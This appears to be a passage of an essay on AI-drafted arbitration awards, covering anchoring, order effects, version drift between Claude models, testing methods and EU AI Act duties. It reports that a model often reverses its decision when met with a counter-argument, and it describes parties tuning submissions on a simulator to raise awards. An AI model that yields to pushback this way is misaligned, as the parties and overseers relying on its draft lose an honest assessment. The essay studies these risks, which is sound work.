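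From this point, the parties do not see the model's work. The human arbitrator edits the model's account of the key issues, the model analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can comment on the analysis. According to Dechert, the arbitrator directs the model to produce the legal analysis and draft award, then revises the result. The arbitrator and the model can therefore influence each other before a draft exists. In tests by Suttle and Lillis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often changed its decision when a counter-argument followed its answer. If the AAA's model has a similar tendency, a passing remark from the arbitrator that the builder seems unreliable could lower the draft award. The arbitrator might then take the lower figure as independent confirmation of that first impression.

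The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. The builder's $2,500 covers both the AAA's administration and the arbitrator's pay. If arbitrators charged $400 an hour, the whole fee would buy about six hours. That may be enough for a small file, but it leaves little time to revalue the work from the receipts. After the award, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors, so they have to notice an anchored figure before signing the award.

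### The draft award as an anchor

Unlike a number rolled on dice, a draft award comes with reasons, and an arbitrator who finds them convincing should follow them. The draft's influence is improper when the figure itself, rather than the reasons, sways the arbitrator. *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* reports experiments in which arbitrators, like judges, were prone to anchoring and framing. The strength of anchoring is uncertain because the arbitrator experiments that Bystranowski and colleagues pooled gave very different results.

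Most research on judges who receive advice from an algorithm is about risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this work and finds at most modest effects on judges' decisions, with large gaps in the evidence. This is some evidence that judges do not simply obey a machine. But a risk score covers only one consideration, while a draft award contains the outcome, the sum and the text. An arbitrator who disagrees with a draft also has to rewrite it, whereas a judge can just ignore a score.

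Researchers have also studied how fair such procedures seem. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which 7,651 people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. The experiments measured how people perceive the human reviewer, so an institution cannot use them to estimate how often that reviewer corrects a mistake.

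No published experiment appears to have given arbitrators different AI drafts of the same award. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Arbitrators could read the builder's file with a draft that awards 14,000, a draft that awards 24,000, or no draft, and both drafts would contain the same general reasons. If arbitrators' own valuations have a standard deviation of 8,000 and the anchoring index is 0.4, the two drafts would produce awards 4,000 apart on average. The experiment would need about 63 arbitrators per draft to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Some arbitrators should also write down a valuation before they see the draft, to test whether doing so reduces anchoring.

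A draft could also reduce anchoring. Suppose an arbitrator working alone has an index of 0.3 for the builder's demand, so raising the demand from 20,000 to 60,000 adds 12,000 to the award. The model's index is 0.1, so the same change adds 4,000 to its draft. If the arbitrator gives the draft 40% of the weight and their own valuation 60%, the award rises by 0.6 × 12,000 + 0.4 × 4,000, or 8,800. If the model's index were 0.5, the award would rise by 15,200, more than if the arbitrator worked alone. Whether a draft reduces anchoring therefore depends on the model's index, which nobody has published for the AAA's model.

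Review has failed in some known cases, though these cases don't show how often it fails. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Québec set aside an arbitrator's award whose key authorities had been invented by an AI system, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. Lawfare reports that two US federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing invented material. Reviewers can detect an invented citation by looking it up. They would probably be less likely to notice that an award is 6,000 too high because of a demand, since it contains no such visible error.

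Familiarity may make reviewers less careful. In a survey reported in the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. Regular users may have learned that it is reliable, or they may have started using it because they already trusted it. Either way, an institution should check whether arbitrators change fewer AI drafts after their first few dozen cases.

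In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a US magistrate judge in Colorado, proposes checks at the moment of decision. The system would ask the judge to frame the issue before it offers anything, then show that wording beside the parties' own. It would also record the judge's first leaning and bring it up again later. Dominguez Braswell warns that a badly designed check could harden a first instinct, and that designers should test whether such checks work instead of assuming it. The Polish experiment supports this warning, because giving an intermediate rating strengthened the recency effect.

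### The same bias in every case

When an institution uses many arbitrators, their personal leanings partly cancel out. Suppose half of them award builders 3,000 too much and the other half award 3,000 too little. A model that always awards builders 1,000 too much is closer to the right figure in every case. But over 10,000 cases its errors move 10 million from householders to builders, while the arbitrators' errors roughly balance. A consumer group therefore has good reason to object to the model, even though a householder with one dispute should prefer it.

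Different models can decide the same real disputes differently. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints to Kleros, a service in which randomly selected members of an online community act as jurors. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean of Kleros gave 99 of these cases to language models, along with the jurors' instructions, and reported the results in *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* on Kluwer Arbitration Blog. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14. Claude's total was closer to that of the human jurors.

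Claude Opus 4.8, the next version, agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. Of the other 11, ten changed from a win for the customer to a win for the company, and one changed the other way. If the changes were only random variation between two runs of one model, with neither direction favoured, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. In one case where the models disagreed, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022, and the company produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer, while Opus 4.8 accepted that the company's defence was weak but held that the customer had not proved the claim.

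The newer version may well be applying the law correctly, since its stricter approach to the burden of proof also explains the one case that moved towards the customer. But a company with 10,000 such complaints a year would win about 900 more of them after an update that neither side had chosen. The Kleros writers want institutions to disclose the model and its version, let parties challenge it, and use panels of several models. They have a commercial interest in large panels, which Kleros sells. A panel also would not remove a bias that all its members share.

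### Trying out drafts on the decider

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its Resolution Simulator, which lets one party submit a construction dispute and receive a simulated decision. The AAA (2026) says the product uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator, and that parties may use it to develop their legal or negotiation strategy. Practitioners writing for Alvarez & Marsal (2026) also expect parties to test submissions on "shadow" models that imitate the AI Arbitrator.

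Suppose the builder's lawyer writes 20 versions of the statement and simulates each one once. If the simulated awards have a standard deviation of 2,000, the best of the 20 will typically be about 3,700 above the average. If half the variance comes from the wording and half from randomness between runs, the chosen wording raises the award by only about 1,900 on average, and the rest of the difference is luck. A lawyer who repeats each simulation several times can pick the best wording more reliably. The human arbitrator may undo some of the advantage, but only by departing from the draft.

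Lawyers have always tailored arguments to the judge, and it is legitimate for a party to use rehearsal to explain its receipts better, but not to choose a demand of 72,000 because that figure happened to produce the highest award. The householder can rehearse too, so the advantages may cancel out between equally well-funded parties. This is least likely when a large contractor with a legal department faces a family.

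If the AAA allowed it, researchers could also use the simulator to check the system. They could submit the same file several times with different demands and measure the anchoring index of something very close to the model that drafts real awards. They could test the effect of wording in the same way. A proper swap test would need access to the AI Arbitrator itself, because the simulator takes only one party's submission.

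### Testing a model before it decides

An operator can test a model on a scale that is impossible with an arbitrator. Imperatrice and colleagues collected 41,500 responses in six days from Jev, a commercial decision model they did not operate. An arbitration institution could rerun 500 closed files 20 times in each of two orders, for a total of 20,000 runs, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

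Their results also show that an operator could misjudge framing effects by checking only a model's choices or by testing only one familiar problem. On Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, Jev chose the certain option in 100% of responses when the wording mentioned gains and 97% when it mentioned losses. But the average probability it gave the risky option was 34 percentage points higher under the loss wording, a shift that could change the decision in a closer case. In an edited version of the problem, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points instead.

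Order had little effect on some tasks and a large effect on others. When Jev had to choose between a programme that eliminated one risk and a programme that prevented more harm overall, it chose the one that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses with the options in one order and 65.6% with them reversed. An operator should therefore run its tests on the kind of case file it handles, and record probabilities as well as verdicts where the model provides them.

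### Where a model fits best

The case for using a model is strongest in small construction disputes with good documents. Receipts and an engineer's report give the model better evidence than the amount claimed, traditional arbitration may cost more than the claim is worth, and either party can refuse to use the model. But the documents have to settle the question. If the builder buried the drains without photographing them, the amount claimed may be the most specific figure in the file, and anchoring is then most likely. In October 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) described its tool as not yet suitable for complex or subjective cases.

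Disputes that depend on a clear legal question also suit a model. In the war-crimes appeal that Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Appeals on which judges split suit a model poorly, because either answer may be defensible and the order of the parties can be enough to change the model's answer.

Whether a model should decide consumer complaints is a harder question. A $60 card charge is too small to justify paying a lawyer or an arbitrator, so without an automated decision many customers would realistically get no decision at all. But the company usually designs the procedure, appears in every case and holds most of the evidence, and the customer may have no real chance to refuse the procedure. A model could reasonably decide such claims if somebody other than the company chose the version of the model and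 the customer could ask a person to decide the claim afresh.

Delay is a serious harm in courts with long backlogs, which strengthens the case for Pakistan's assistant. Most of its uses leave the decision with the judge. Preparing a draft judgment before the judge has formed a view is riskier because a number in the draft could influence the defendant's sentence, and the time saved would not justify that.

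For now, claims for pain and suffering, disputes about which witness is lying, and questions of criminal guilt are poor candidates for decision by language models. A claim for mental anguish has no receipts to offset the anchoring effect of the amount demanded. Quinn Emanuel reports that some practitioners doubt software can judge credibility. In the Polish cases, the order of the evidence changed both the models' and the judges' ratings of guilt, though GPT-5.2's ratings changed less than the judges'. The risk of wrongful imprisonment and the small sample of six cases are better reasons for caution than this order effect.

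### What the rules require

The EU AI Act classes as high-risk some systems that assist courts or do similar work in alternative dispute resolution. This classification brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives judgment-drafting systems as an example. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 19, 2026 include arbitration in this category. The category covers proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, so a purely advisory award, which the AAA also offers, might fall outside it.

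Addleshaw Goddard explains that the draft guidelines treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, so it does not exempt a system from that category. A service like the AAA's would therefore probably count as high-risk if it came within the Act's territorial scope, even though an arbitrator finalises every award.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments came into force on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for stand-alone systems of this kind as December 2, 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives a final deadline of August 2, 2030.

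Arbitration bodies and courts have concentrated on who decides. A guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) bars arbitrators from relinquishing their decision-making, according to Legal Futures' *Arbitrators who use AI warned against "cognitive inertia"*. In its ruling on the invented authorities, the Québec court set guidelines for drafting awards with AI, and BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) notes that they also apply to judicial decisions. An arbitrator could sincerely obey a duty to decide personally and still be anchored by an AI draft, just as the dice anchored the German lawyers even though most of them called the result irrelevant.

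The AI Act comes closest to requiring the missing tests. Providers of high-risk systems must test them and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must also design the systems so that human overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A regulator could reasonably expect swap and anchor tests under these duties, but the Act does not name them. The AAA's rules do not mention testing.

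Parties to an arbitration can adopt safeguards without waiting for a regulator, because the procedure depends on their consent. A contract could require the institution to name the model version, prepare two drafts, each with a different party presented first, and show the arbitrator both if their conclusions differ. It could also require the arbitrator to record a valuation before reading either draft. The builder and the householder are unlikely to think of this before work starts on a kitchen, so for small disputes the institution would have to include such terms in its standard rules.
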